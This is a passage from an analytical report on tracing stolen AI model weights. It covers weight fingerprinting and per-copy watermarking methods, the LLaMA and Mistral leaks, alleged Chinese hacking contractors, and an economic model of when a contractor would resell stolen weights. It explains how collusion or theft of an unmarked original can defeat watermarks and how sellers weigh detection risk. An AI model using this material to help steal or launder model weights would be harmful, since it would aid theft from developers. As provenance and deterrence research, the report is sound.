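Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, propose a natural fingerprint for investigators who have the files. Each layer of a language model has an attention mechanism, which uses four large tables of weights to relate each word to others in the text. Yoon and colleagues calculate the standard deviation of each table, which measures how widely its numbers vary, and plot it for every layer to get four curves per model. They rescale the curves so that only the shapes matter and calculate how closely the curves of two models correlate. A correlation of 1 means that the shapes are identical.

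Among twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Models with a known common origin looked much more alike. NVIDIA trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further to make one version of its Nemotron model, and the two models' curves are almost identical. The curves also stayed similar when Alibaba rebuilt a small Qwen model with a different internal structure.

It is less clear how much further training this fingerprint can survive. The most extreme example is Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, which Huawei says it trained on 13 trillion tokens. Its curves had an average correlation of 0.927 with those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon and colleagues conclude that Huawei built its model from Alibaba's, and that the fingerprint survived all the training since. This is circular as evidence of durability, because they inferred that one model came from the other from the similarity of the weights.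 If Huawei did train Pangu from scratch, the result is a false match. Some pairs within the Qwen family also reached about 0.9, so a high score between two models from the same company might not prove that one derives from the other.

*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* is more cautious about fingerprints of this kind. It rates them as reliable after mild further training but typically weak after larger changes, unless the method is specifically designed to handle those changes. One such change is distillation, which produces a model that never contained the original's weights.

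*EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) describes a test for investigators who can only send requests to a model. The developer first plants a fingerprint by briefly training the model on 100 ordinary texts, such as news articles. To test a suspect model later, the developer checks whether it gives those exact texts an unusually high probability compared with versions in which 30% of the words or word pieces have been changed. A second model, trained on 1,000 similar texts, shows how large a difference to expect from a model that never saw the original 100.

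With this test Xu and colleagues recognised 97–100% of the planted texts, at a setting that wrongly flagged no more than 5% of other texts. A stolen model would give a positive result on nearly all of the 100 texts, and an unrelated model on about five. The models tested had seven or eight billion parameters, and nobody had altered them since planting the fingerprint. Xu and colleagues say the method also withstands later changes. But the test needs the probability of each word as well as the answer, and the operator of a criminal service has no reason to provide those probabilities.

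Neither kind of fingerprint shows which copy leaked. All copies of the model have the same curves and have memorised the same texts.

### Telling one copy from another

A developer can tell copies of a model's weights apart by hiding a small, unique mark in each one. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues published a method for this called PPMoE, designed for companies that license their weights to many customers. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them.

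Each customer's copy carries a codeword. In the standard version this has 16 positions, each with one of four possible symbols, so the number of possible codewords is:

4¹⁶ ≈ 4.3 billion

The developer first trains 64 small sets of weight changes, one for each symbol at each position. To make a customer's copy, it adds the 16 sets that spell out that customer's codeword. Each position also has a secret trigger phrase. When a request contains the phrase, the changes lead the router to choose an expert that stands for the symbol at that position. Ordinary requests don't contain the triggers, so the model handles them almost as before.

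Preparation took 1.3 hours for one small model and 2.1 hours for another on a single accelerator. After that, each new copy took a few seconds at most. A company could therefore mark thousands of copies with little extra computing time.

An owner that obtains a leaked copy's files can read the codeword by running the model with each trigger to see which experts the router chooses, or by comparing the weights with its private, unmarked original. Both methods recovered every position of the codeword in tests on 50 copies of each of five models. In another test, with as many as 10,000 customers, both methods identified the right customer every time.

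If the owner can only query the model, it builds versions with different codewords and works out which version would be most likely to give the answers it received. This took 128 requests per copy when the service returned only text. Liu and colleagues report that they identified at least 98.8% of individual codeword positions correctly and recovered the whole codeword for 234 of 240 copies (97.5%). A company with 10,000 customers uses only about one in 430,000 of the possible codewords, so a codeword with an error in one position would probably match no customer rather than the wrong one.

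The marks also survived brief further training. The owner could still read at least 98% of positions by using the triggers on the files, and all of them from outputs. In one attack on the marks, the triggers revealed only 33% to 59% of positions, but comparing the weights still recovered all of them. Investigators who have the files can therefore recover the marks much more reliably than those who can only use a service.

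Several customers might combine their copies to blur the marks. The results below give the largest group in which Liu and colleagues correctly identified every member in every trial.

| Codeword | 100 customers | 1,000 customers | 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 positions, 4 symbols | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 16 positions, 4 symbols | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| 12 positions, 16 symbols | 64 | 50 | 20 |

Longer codewords and larger alphabets make it easier to identify which customers combined their copies. Having more customers makes it harder, because different groups become more likely to produce the same blend of symbols. When the evidence fits more than one group, the owner accuses no one. A contractor that has stolen a single copy has nothing to combine it with, so this weakness probably matters less for theft than for licensing.

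Using PPMoE for a frontier model raises bigger doubts. The largest model tested had 30.5 billion parameters, about 1% of the size of Kimi K3. Marking also made the models less accurate. They kept an average of 96.9% of their original accuracy across four kinds of task, but the coding score of one, Moonlight, fell from 55.8% to 49.9%. A developer that competes on small differences in quality might not accept that loss.

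PPMoE also depends on the unmarked original staying secret. That assumption is reasonable when the suspects are customers who received only marked copies. But a hacker who breaks into the developer's own network might take the original, which has no codeword. To guard against this, a developer would have to mark the copies on its own machines too, and protect the original better than the marked copies.

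### How Meta and Mistral traced their leaks

The best-known attempts to trace leaked weights followed the leaks of Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model. The Verge Today's *Meta ai language model llama leak online misuse* reports that LLaMA appeared on the message board 4chan on 3 March 2023. A researcher confirmed that the leaked model was LLaMA by matching it to Meta's official version.

A careless mistake left a clue to the leaker's identity among the leaked files. An AI researcher who uses the name shawwn (2023) began downloading the files and found a working link to Meta's servers. He concluded that Meta had sent it to the leaker. He used the link to download the model directly from Meta, then told other people about it. Meta disabled the link within two hours.

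shawwn thought that Meta could find the leaker by looking up whom it had sent the link to. This is plausible, but he was guessing how Meta's approval system worked. Meta would not discuss where the leak came from, and it does not seem to have named anyone publicly. Even a successful search would have identified the person whose link it was, who might have shared it with a colleague or had it stolen. The link was also in a separate file, so an investigator with only the weights would not have had this clue.

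Three months later, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and what it had done to track the model's spread. Meta does not appear to have published an answer, so outsiders can't tell how many suspects there were.

In January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model on Hugging Face. Users suspected that it was Mistral's, partly because it used the same prompt format as Mistral's other models. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed this within days. He blamed an early customer's employee and said that the leaked version was watermarked.

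Mensch's statement mentioned the model, the customer whose copy leaked and the person responsible, whom he did not name. He did not say how Mistral knew where the leak came from. The watermark could have identified the customer if each customer's copy had a different one, but a watermark shared by all the copies would have shown only that the model was Mistral's. Mistral might also have found the source by asking its customers, since it had given the model to only a few.

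A natural fingerprint could have confused an investigator here, because Mistral had built the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2. If the fingerprint survived the retraining, the leaked model would have resembled Llama 2 and perhaps other models built from it. To show that the leaked model was Mistral's, the investigator would have needed to compare it with Mistral's private version.

The public knows of a clue that might have identified the LLaMA leaker, but not whether Meta followed it up. Mistral's conclusion about its own leak is public, but its evidence is not. Neither case shows that a mark in the weights has ever identified a leaker. Both leaks began with people who had permission to hold the model, so the developer had a list of suspects, but a hacking contractor would not be on such a list.

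### What a mark would show about a contractor

Suppose that a frontier developer puts a different mark in the copy of its model weights at each of its data centres. If stolen weights turn up, the mark shows which data centre they came from. It contains nothing about the thief, but the developer can then search that site's records for signs of the break-in, which might lead to the contractor.

It is much less use for finding out who sold the weights. The contractor's copy, the patron's copy and every buyer's copy all carry the same mark, because each is an exact copy of the stolen files. The patron could tell its own copy apart only by adding a second mark after delivery. What it could then learn from a leaked copy would depend on which marks were present:

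| Marks in the leaked copy | Most likely source | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's only | The contractor, or someone who got the weights from it | Another thief took the same copy, or someone removed the patron's mark |
| The developer's and the patron's | The patron's own agency, or someone it gave the weights to | Someone stole the patron's copy |
| Neither | Unclear | A separate theft of the unmarked original, or removal of both marks |

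Finding the patron's mark in leaked weights would largely clear the contractor, which would benefit an honest one. Not finding it would be weaker evidence against the contractor, because the mark's absence could have other explanations. The patron would also need staff who could mark a model without its developer's help, and they would have to mark it before the weights spread through the patron's own agencies. No public evidence suggests that any state patron marks stolen weights.

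Even a mark that pointed clearly to the contractor's copy would not show whether the firm had sold it or an employee had copied it privately. Investigators would have to establish that through ordinary intelligence work, such as following payments, intercepting messages and recruiting informants. This work can identify a seller without any mark in the goods, as it did with Williams, whom agents confronted with his contracts and payment records. A contractor could therefore be caught even if the weights don't identify it.

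### When investigators have nothing to test

Every test described so far needs either the model's files or the ability to query it, and a buyer that runs the weights privately on its own machines provides neither. Some of the model's output may still reach other people, for example as a fraudulent email or attack code. But PPMoE needs the model's replies to secret triggers, and Xu and colleagues' test needs its probabilities for particular texts, so neither could use such output.

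This makes an intelligence agency a fairly safe customer, as long as it keeps the model to itself. A public service built on stolen weights is much riskier, because an investigator could subscribe and send the 128 requests that PPMoE needs. The risk of selling through a broker falls in between, since the broker may offer the files to several customers, one of whom may be working for the police or the developer.

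Private use may not stay private, though. The contractor gets paid once but depends on the buyer's security for as long as the buyer keeps the files. Suppose that there is a 5% chance each year that a particular buyer's copy gets out. Over five years the chance is:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

If two buyers each have an independent 5% chance of leaking the weights in any year, the chance of at least one leak within five years is about 40%. The 5% is an invented figure. By the fifth year the model would probably be worth very little to anyone, but investigators could still use the files to identify which model the thief took and, if it was marked, where it came from. So a leak could still hurt the contractor even if it came too late to hurt the buyer.

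### How suspicion builds up

When the weights turn up, the patron will probably have to judge the contractor on incomplete evidence. Suppose ten parties had copies and the patron thinks each is equally likely to be the source. The patron then starts with a 10% probability that the contractor leaked them.

The patron now learns that the weights went on sale a week after the contractor delivered them. Suppose that this timing has a 40% chance of occurring if the contractor is the source and a 10% chance if anyone else is. It is then four times as likely in the contractor's case, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

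(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 31%

The probability for each of the other nine holders has fallen to just under 8%, so the contractor is now four times as likely as any one of them to be the source. But there is still a 69% chance that the source is one of those nine.

A second piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the figure to 64%, and a third would raise it to 88%, but only if the pieces are independent. Two reports from the same informant should not count as two pieces of evidence.

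The number of possible sources matters as much as the evidence. If marks or other inquiries had already reduced the ten holders to three, the probability that the contractor was the source would start at 33%, and the timing alone would raise it to 67%. With twenty holders, it would start at 5% and reach only 17%. The patron may not know how many holders there are, because other thieves may have taken the same model. It may also have reason to suspect some holders more than others, and a contractor with a history of selling stolen data would probably start well above 10%.

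Tracing is more dangerous to the contractor than the technical results alone would suggest. A criminal court should not convict anyone on a 31% chance of guilt, but a patron can stop giving a contractor work without a conviction, and it might decide that 31% is too high for someone it trusts with secrets.

A low standard of proof also threatens contractors that never sold anything, which makes it a weaker deterrent. Suppose the patron punishes the contractor whenever the weights go on sale within a week of delivery, and that this gives the contractor a 40% chance of punishment if it sells the weights and a 10% chance if someone else does. A contractor that expects the weights to leak anyway would then raise its risk of punishment by only 30 percentage points by selling them itself.

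## What the state patron can detect and punish

An extra 30 percentage points of risk could deter a sale if the punishment were severe enough, but the patron first has to find out about the sale. Keeping a copy or approaching another customer is what economists call hidden action, meaning conduct that the patron can't observe.

The usual remedy is to reduce the contractor's reward when the patron observes something that cheating makes more likely. For stolen weights, this might be the model turning up abroad, an intercepted message to a foreign buyer, or an employee's unexplained wealth. Such evidence can incriminate a contractor, but a sale to a discreet buyer may leave none, so the patron can't treat a lack of evidence as proof of honesty.

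A contractor considering a sale would compare the price with the expected punishment, which is the chance of being identified multiplied by the resulting loss. The loss can include future contracts, protection from foreign arrest, property, liberty and, in some countries, life. It should also reflect the possibility that the patron identifies the seller and does nothing. Suppose that punishment would cost the contractor $20 million, that selling adds a 30% chance of being identified, and that the patron punishes half the sellers it identifies. The expected punishment is then:

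0.3 × 0.5 × $20 million = $3 million

### What American prosecutors allege

The best public evidence of what Chinese agencies let their contractors sell comes from charges that American prosecutors unsealed in March 2025 against 12 Chinese nationals. Eight worked for i-Soon, and two were officers of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police. The other two were Yin Kecheng, a hacker, and Zhou Shuai, who allegedly sold data that Yin stole. When prosecutors announced the charges, all 12 were still at large and no court had tested the allegations.

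The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* (2025) alleges that i-Soon sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of the police ministry and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The indictment, *United States of America v. Wu Haibo*, makes the slightly narrower claim that i-Soon "worked with" at least 43 bureaus and sold its products to several of them. It also alleges that the bureaus sometimes operate independently of one another, so i-Soon could look for a second customer within the government.

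i-Soon may have given material commissioned by one Chinese government customer to another without the first one's approval. Prosecutors allege that in February 2017 its employees broke into the email account of a Hong Kong newspaper executive on police orders and gave the data to a police officer, and that three months later they also gave data from the account to the Ministry of State Security. The indictment does not state whether the ministry paid, whether it received the same emails, or whether the police approved.

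According to the U.S. Department of Justice, only some of Yin and Zhou's customers had connections to the Chinese government or military. Their indictment, *United States of America v. Yin Kecheng*, alleges that their group stole material about electromagnetic weapons and warship design centres and sold the data, or access to it, to customers.

Zhou also seems to have worked for the state. The Record's *US charges Chinese nationals in cyberattacks on Treasury, dissidents and more* reports the US Treasury's view that in 2020 he was working from a list of intelligence requirements, including telecommunications and border-crossing data, that almost certainly came from China's intelligence services. If the allegations are right, he both took government assignments and sold stolen data to private customers.

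### Do patrons tolerate side sales?

These allegations could mean that Chinese agencies don't mind what their contractors sell elsewhere. Yin and Zhou allegedly hacked for profit for more than a decade, and prosecutors linked Yin to a break-in at the US Treasury Department as late as December 2024. Nothing public suggests that China punished either man.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the contractors stole so indiscriminately that much of the data was of no interest to the Chinese government, and they sold that data to others. This suggests that the government's tolerance of outside sales was limited to data it didn't want. It would have good reason to punish a contractor for selling model weights that it wanted to keep to itself.

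Showing that a patron tolerates the second kind of sale would require a case in which it valued the material, knew that an outsider had bought it, and did not punish the contractor. The warship material might qualify, since a military would presumably want it, but prosecutors did not name the buyers, who could have been the Chinese military. The police clearly valued the Hong Kong emails, because they had ordered the theft, but the emails went to another ministry, not to an outsider. The charges therefore provide little evidence of how a patron would react to losing an exclusive copy of a frontier model.

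Whether the patron punishes a resale may depend largely on where the buyer is. Edward Martin, then the interim US attorney in Washington, accused the hackers of making money from stolen data by "selling it across China". A Chinese agency might forgive a contractor that sold American weights to a Chinese AI company, because the sale could help China's AI industry. An offer to a foreign intelligence agency would look much more like espionage.

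### Sentences for selling secrets

Chinese courts have imposed death sentences for selling state secrets abroad. People's Daily's *Researcher sentenced to death for selling state secrets after resignation*, which relays an article by the Ministry of State Security, describes an assistant engineer named Liu who copied classified files before leaving a research institute. He later fell into debt and offered the files to a foreign spy agency, which paid very little for them and broke off contact.

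Liu tried again within months, travelling to several countries. Chinese officers had been monitoring his communications with foreign intelligence agencies and arrested him. As with Liu, a buyer might cheat a contractor selling weights, and the contractor's own government might catch it by watching foreign spies, without examining a copy of the model.

A small payment offers little protection from punishment. Associated Press' *China sentences an official to death for spying and leaking national secrets* (2026) reports that an official named Ma gave a foreign service 35 pieces of classified information for a total of about $150,000, or roughly $4,300 each. In a third case, described in Hands Off Cain's *China* (2025), a former ministry official named Zhang received a death sentence with a two-year reprieve, which Chinese courts normally commute to life imprisonment if the prisoner behaves.

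These cases may exaggerate the usual punishment. Chinese courts typically do not publish information about state security cases, according to the Associated Press, while the security ministry and a government-linked publisher increasingly publicise arrests as warnings. The ministry and the publisher therefore have a reason to choose frightening examples. All three men also disclosed China's own secrets, whereas the weights would belong to an American company. A Chinese court might treat the two differently, although the government could declare the stolen weights, or the theft itself, a state secret.

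Russia has punished people in private cybersecurity firms as well as officials. Rodionov (2019) reported that a Moscow military court sentenced Sergei Mikhailov, a former officer of the Federal Security Service (FSB), to 22 years for treason. Ruslan Stoyanov, who led an investigation team at the security company Kaspersky Lab, got 14 years. Meduza's *Russian military court sentences two former cybersecurity officials* (2019) reports that they had allegedly sold the FBI confidential files about a Russian businessman. The court also fined them, but only about $6,000 and $2,300.

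Ilya Sachkov, who founded the security company Group-IB, also received 14 years for treason, a charge he denied. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Court sentences IT entrepreneur Ilya Sachkov to 14 years behind bars* (2023) cites a Bloomberg report that the case may have concerned information he gave the United States about Fancy Bear, a hacking group with alleged links to Russian intelligence. Helping a non-Western government can bring the same sentence. Another former FSB officer got 14 years for passing secrets to China, according to The Moscow Times' *Former FSB Officer Handed 14 Years For Passing Secrets to China*.

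An American court sentenced Williams to 87 months, about half as long as Stoyanov's or Sachkov's sentence. None of the three had stolen foreign data for a government and then resold it, so their sentences show how severely a state can punish, but not what a contractor should expect.

Past tolerance is also a poor guide to what the state will punish. According to one interpretation in The Moscow Times (2019), Russia used the Mikhailov and Stoyanov verdicts to signal that it would now punish forms of cooperation it had previously allowed. A contractor that has sold unwanted data for years without trouble could wrongly assume that selling model weights will be tolerated too.

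### Why the patron might not carry out its threat

A contractor might pay an official for protection. Russian criminals call such a protector a "roof", according to Krebs on Security. DFRLab's *Take the Bribe but Watch Your Back* (2024) describes Grigory Tsaregorodtsev, an FSB officer who discovered in 2016 that a group of hackers was stealing payment card data and asked them for a bribe. In February 2022, police from the interior ministry, which is separate from the FSB, arrested six of the hackers and soon learned about the payments.

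The Record's *Ex-FSB officer sentenced to 9 years in prison for helping Russian hackers* puts the bribe at $1.7 million. The court also fined Tsaregorodtsev about $3.5 million and confiscated his property, according to Global Cyber Strategies' *Why Russia Imprisoned a Security Officer for Taking Cybercriminal Payoffs*. His lawyers argued that he was guilty of fraud, not bribery, because he had not provided the protection he promised.

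A bureau that wants a contractor's services may shield it from another bureau's complaints, but a rival agency may also be glad to expose the arrangement.

Protection is also expensive. The hackers' bribe was larger than the $1.3 million that Williams is known to have received for all his stolen tools. Protos' *Russian investigator handed 16 years in jail for accepting 1,032-bitcoin bribe* describes another Russian case, in which Marat Tambiyev agreed not to confiscate a hacking group's bitcoin and received half of it. A contractor that sold weights for $4 million and gave half to a protector would keep $2 million, and an official who could himself be prosecuted would know about the sale.

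Rare skills may protect a contractor from punishment and cost less than bribes. A team that has stolen one frontier model has shown that it can do something few others can. The patron will want a newer model within months and may not get one if it imprisons the team. The contractor knows this, so the threat of prison is less believable.

Ordinary hackers are easier to replace. Security Affairs' *Hacking firm I-Soon data leak revealed Chinese gov hacking capabilities* quotes the security firm SentinelOne describing a competitive market of hackers for hire. Margin Research's *Same Same, but Different* (2024) explains that Chinese firms, including i-Soon, find talent through hacking competitions. A patron that can't replace a team could still punish it without imprisoning anyone, by taking the proceeds, cutting the next fee, or making the team work under supervision.

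The patron may also hesitate to prosecute because a public trial would reveal its own theft. Closed trials partly remove this obstacle. SecurityWeek reports that the judges in the Mikhailov case heard several months of evidence behind closed doors. But a secret trial does less to deter other contractors, because they don't hear about the punishment.

A contractor could also protect itself by threatening to publish its records of earlier operations. The leak of i-Soon's files in February 2024 showed how much such records can reveal. Jamestown Foundation's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community* counts more than 570 files and suggests that the exposure could lead to investigations and reforms of the contractor system. Nobody has publicly established who leaked the files or why, so the case does not show that a contractor would dare to blackmail its patron.

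### How the patron can buy or enforce loyalty

The patron can punish a contractor without going to court by withholding future work. Suppose government contracts earn a firm $2 million in profit each year. If the firm expects five more years of work, it has $10 million to lose, ignoring interest, and a 30% chance of losing that work costs it $3 million on average. If it expects only one more year, the same risk costs it $600,000. A struggling firm is especially likely to sell because it needs the money and has less future business to lose.

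i-Soon seems to have struggled at times. Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) reports that its founders repeatedly discussed weak sales and their need for more government contracts. Its problems probably grew after the leak. Risky Bulletin's *US indicts i-Soon and APT27 hackers* calls the firm "technically dead and buried" as a contractor, but the research it quotes, by Natto Thoughts, is more cautious. Natto Thoughts judged that i-Soon was still operating but probably found it harder to win contracts, because the leak had damaged its reputation. A contractor can evidently lose business over a leak even if nobody has shown that its management caused it.

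A firm that one bureau refuses to rehire might still find work with dozens of others, but the state can also act against the firm as a whole. Kwiatkowski (2024) notes in *A deep dive into the I-Soon leak* that i-Soon was a certified supplier to the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau and held a secrecy qualification for weapons-related work. If the authorities withdrew such approvals, the firm could lose many customers at once.

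American charges may also tie a hacker more closely to the patron, because a hacker facing them has few safe places to go after falling out with their own government. The i-Soon defendants face up to 20 years in prison on one count and five on another, according to *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. The US government has offered up to $10 million for information about them, and up to $2 million each for information leading to the arrest and conviction of Yin and Zhou.

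A patron could hold back part of the contractor's fee and pay it only if the weights do not appear elsewhere. It would not have to wait long, since open-weight models may catch up within four to ten months. If the patron held back $10 million and selling raised the chance of detection by 30 percentage points, selling would cost the contractor $3 million on average. But an honest contractor with a 10% chance of being blamed for someone else's leak would lose $1 million on average, and so would ask for a higher fee. The contractor would also have to trust the patron to pay the money it held back. No public evidence shows that state patrons pay hackers this way.

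The most direct solution is to keep the stolen files off the contractor's machines. Yin allegedly sent data from several victims to a server associated with one of his personal accounts, where he could easily have kept a copy. i-Soon also trained police to hack and sold tools that government employees could use themselves. Prosecutors allege that in 2018 the police used one of these tools to break into the email of an American newspaper employee. A contractor that only supplies the tool doesn't need to receive what the customer steals with it.

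Stealing a frontier model would probably take more skill than running a purchased tool, so the contractor's own hackers might have to work on the patron's premises. They would then have less opportunity to copy the weights, although the NSA contractor Harold Martin took secret files home from secure government sites for years. This arrangement would also defeat one purpose of hiring a contractor, because investigators who traced the theft to government machines would have found the patron. Prosecutors allege that the Chinese ministries used private companies to hide their own involvement, and a patron that wants to do the same has to give up some control over the files.

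### The company and its employees

An employee who secretly sells a copy keeps the whole price, while the company loses its contracts if the sale is detected. Suppose a buyer offers $1 million and the company has $10 million in future profit at stake. If selling raised the chance of detection by 30 percentage points, the owners would expect to lose $3 million and would refuse, even without the threat of prison. An employee who thinks prison is unlikely, and so expects to lose only a job, may find the same offer very attractive.

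Losing the job may not be much of a deterrent. Margin Research notes that employees of indicted hacking firms can move to similar ones, although an employee whom the patron suspects of selling secrets would have a harder time. The i-Soon leak revealed that staff were dissatisfied, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Risky Bulletin reports that employees used the company's equipment to hack for their own profit. The indictment describes hacking on the company's own initiative but does not allege that employees hacked for themselves.

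People who leave a contractor can take their contacts with them. Prosecutors allege that Chen Cheng, i-Soon's former chief operating officer, had left the company by late 2022 and tried to sell the Ministry of State Security access to South Korean foreign ministry inboxes that an associate had hacked. Liu took files when he resigned. The patron can't deter former employees by threatening to cancel the company's contracts, so it is left with surveillance and criminal law.

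The risk also grows with the number of people who can reach the files. If ten employees could copy the weights and each has an independent 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

With twenty people it is about 33%. The 2% is invented, but the numbers show why subcontracting could matter. Margin Research describes a Chinese industry in which some firms bid for government work directly and others work with large prime contractors. A patron that hires one company may not know how many people at other companies will handle the weights.

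The patron can hold the company responsible for whatever its employees do, which gives the owners a reason to limit access and watch their staff. But if the company would lose its contracts over any leak, owners who discover one will be tempted to cover it up. To hear about leaks early, the patron would have to punish a company less for reporting one than for hiding it.

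## When keeping and reselling pays: the full calculation

A contractor that still has a copy can compare what a sale would bring with what it might cost. Let R be the resale value, q the chance that someone identifies the contractor as the seller, and L the loss from punishment. If capture also costs the contractor its proceeds, selling pays when:

(1 − q)R > qL

Rearranging this gives the break-even probability, the chance of being caught at which selling and not selling are worth the same:

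break-even probability = R ÷ (R + L)

If L is $20 million, the break-even probability is about 9% when R is $2 million, 38% when R is $12.5 million and 71% when R is $50 million. These inputs only illustrate the method, because nobody has measured any of the three quantities for stolen weights.

The approach comes from economics. Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility, the average satisfaction over all the possible outcomes, is higher than that person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. He wrote the expected utility of an offence as:

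p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U converts money into satisfaction. The break-even formula is a simple version that assumes the contractor cares only about average income. It sets f at R + L because a contractor who is caught also loses the proceeds.

In practice, capture may not take away all the proceeds. Zero Day reports that Williams had to forfeit a $1.5 million house, but he had already spent more than $718,000 on holidays. If a seller loses only half the proceeds, the break-even probability becomes R ÷ (½R + L). For a $2 million sale, the probability rises only slightly, to 9.5%. But a $50 million sale would pay even if capture were certain, because the seller would keep $25 million of the proceeds and have $20 million in other losses.

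The formula also assumes that a contractor won't be punished if it doesn't sell. A contractor that might be punished for somebody else's leak has less to lose by selling. If that chance is 10%, the break-even probability rises to (R + 0.1L) ÷ (R + L), which is 18% for a $2 million sale, twice as high as before.

### Putting a price on prison or death

Becker measured the cost of prison as the prisoner's lost earnings plus the value he places on his lost freedom and consumption. Williams earned about $775,000 in 2024, so an 87-month sentence would cost him about $5.6 million in earnings. The court also ordered him to pay $10 million on top of his proceeds, which brings the total to $15.6 million before counting his freedom. That is fairly close to the $20 million used here, but his real financial loss may be much smaller because a court can order a person to pay more than he will ever have.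 A hacker earning $50,000 a year would lose only about $360,000 in pay from the same sentence.

Death is harder to price. People accept small risks of death for money when they take dangerous jobs, so they might also accept a small chance of execution for enough money. But most people would refuse any sum in exchange for certain death, so one can't calculate L by scaling up the payment they would accept for a small risk. Treating L as infinite doesn't work either, because it implies that nobody would ever sell secrets where the penalty could be death, and the Chinese official named Ma did so for about $150,000 in total.

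Ma may have thought capture very unlikely, or may not have known what the penalty would be. The US Office of Justice Programs notes that criminals know little about the punishments for particular crimes. It also quotes the National Academy of Sciences, which found that research does not show whether the death penalty increases homicide, decreases it or has no effect. The decision to sell depends on what the seller believes L to be, which could be far from the actual punishment.

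The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, argues that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. He cites a programme in Richmond, Virginia, that threatened offenders with much longer prison terms for gun crimes and had no apparent deterrent effect. Under California's "three strikes" law, by contrast, arrest rates were about 20% lower among people who faced a very long sentence for their next serious conviction than among similar people who did not. In an experiment with unpaid fines, the threat of even a short time in prison was powerful when it was imminent and likely.

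These studies concern ordinary offenders and debtors, and a company with government contracts may calculate more carefully. But under the break-even formula, too, doubling the chance of being caught (q) deters more than doubling the loss if caught (L). If R is $10 million, L is $20 million and q is 20%, the contractor can expect to gain $4 million by selling. Doubling L reduces the expected gain to zero, while doubling q turns it into a loss of $2 million, because the contractor is then also more likely to lose its proceeds. Nagin adds that someone can lose social and economic standing through an arrest alone. A contractor could similarly lose its reputation as soon as its patron identified it, whatever the sentence.

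### One sale or several

If each sale carries an independent 10% risk of capture, five sales carry a total risk of:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Income may grow much more slowly, because the price tends to collapse once a buyer can also resell the weights. Suppose the first sale brings $5 million, each later sale brings $500,000, and L is $20 million.

| Sales | Chance of capture | Total income if not caught | Expected gain |
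|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| 2 | 19% | $5.5 million | $0.7 million |
| 3 | 27% | $6 million | −$1 million |
| 5 | 41% | $7 million | −$4.1 million |

A second sale puts the proceeds of the first at risk as well. To be worth making, it would have to bring in at least:

0.1 × ($5 million + $20 million) ÷ 0.9 ≈ $2.8 million

This favours one discreet sale to a buyer who wants exclusivity. In the earlier example, such a buyer paid $5 million, while two buyers who expected to share the weights paid $2 million each. At the same 10% risk per sale, the exclusive sale has an expected gain of $2.5 million, and the two shared sales together have an expected loss of about $0.6 million.

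A moderate threat of punishment could raise the price of the contractor's first sale while preventing later ones. A buyer normally has no reason to believe a promise of exclusivity. But if he knows that a second sale would bring only $2 million and that the contractor needs $2.8 million to justify the risk, he can believe the contractor won't make one, and he may pay more.

The sales may not be independent. If the same informant or payment record would expose all of them, five sales might be little riskier than one. But each sale adds customers who could talk and copies that could leak, so the risk of exposure may rise with each sale. If it is 10% for the first sale and increases by five percentage points each time, the total risk for five sales is 68%.

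Sellers may not notice their risk growing. Exploring the Problem Space (2022), a blog, quotes another review by Nagin, which found that experienced offenders think punishment is less likely than novices do, and that people's estimates depend partly on whether they have avoided capture before. A contractor that has made four sales without being caught might therefore worry least about the fifth, even though investigators could by then have collected evidence from all four.

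A contractor that already expects to be caught has another reason to keep selling, because each further sale adds less to its total risk. Suppose it has an 80% chance of being caught for earlier sales and can spend any new money before that happens. A further sale that carries a 10% risk on its own raises the total only to 82%, which adds $400,000 to the expected loss if L is $20 million. Williams made his last sale during the FBI's investigation, although nobody knows whether he reasoned this way.

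Ali and colleagues conclude that people who can't prevent resale have little incentive to acquire information. This does not make a contractor much less likely to resell, because the patron has already paid for the theft and the resale price only has to make up for the added risk.

### Keeping a copy without selling it

A contractor that would lose by selling now can still keep a copy in case its circumstances change. Economists call this an option, because the holder may sell later but doesn't have to.

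Suppose that R is $8 million, q is 30% and L is $20 million. Selling at once has an expected loss of $0.4 million. Four months later the weights are worth half as much, but the patron has refused to pay and ended the relationship. The contractor no longer has future contracts to lose, so L has fallen to $5 million. Selling now has an expected gain of:

0.7 × $4 million − 0.3 × $5 million = $1.3 million

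If the patron had waited eight months to break with the contractor, R would have been only $2 million, and the contractor would have expected to lose $0.1 million on a sale. The option to resell therefore loses its value within months, even though the contractor can keep the files indefinitely.

A contractor that had to flee might also want the copy. It would need money, and its patron could no longer punish it easily. But fleeing could expose it to arrest on American charges, and it would be in an unfamiliar country, looking for buyers while the weights went out of date.

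If the patron has a 20% chance of breaking with the contractor at four months, and there is no other occasion to sell, the option to resell is worth 0.2 × $1.3 million, or $260,000. Storage costs far less than that. But if the patron would punish keeping a copy as severely as selling one, a 1.3% chance of the patron finding the copy would cancel out the benefit. An employee of the contractor could also steal the copy and sell it, and the owners could then be blamed for a sale that earned them nothing.

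### Ransom and publication

The contractor could demand a much larger ransom from the developer than a private buyer would pay for the weights, since the developer may lose more than any buyer would gain. But if the contractor has already delivered the weights to a government, paying the ransom could at most prevent further leaks.

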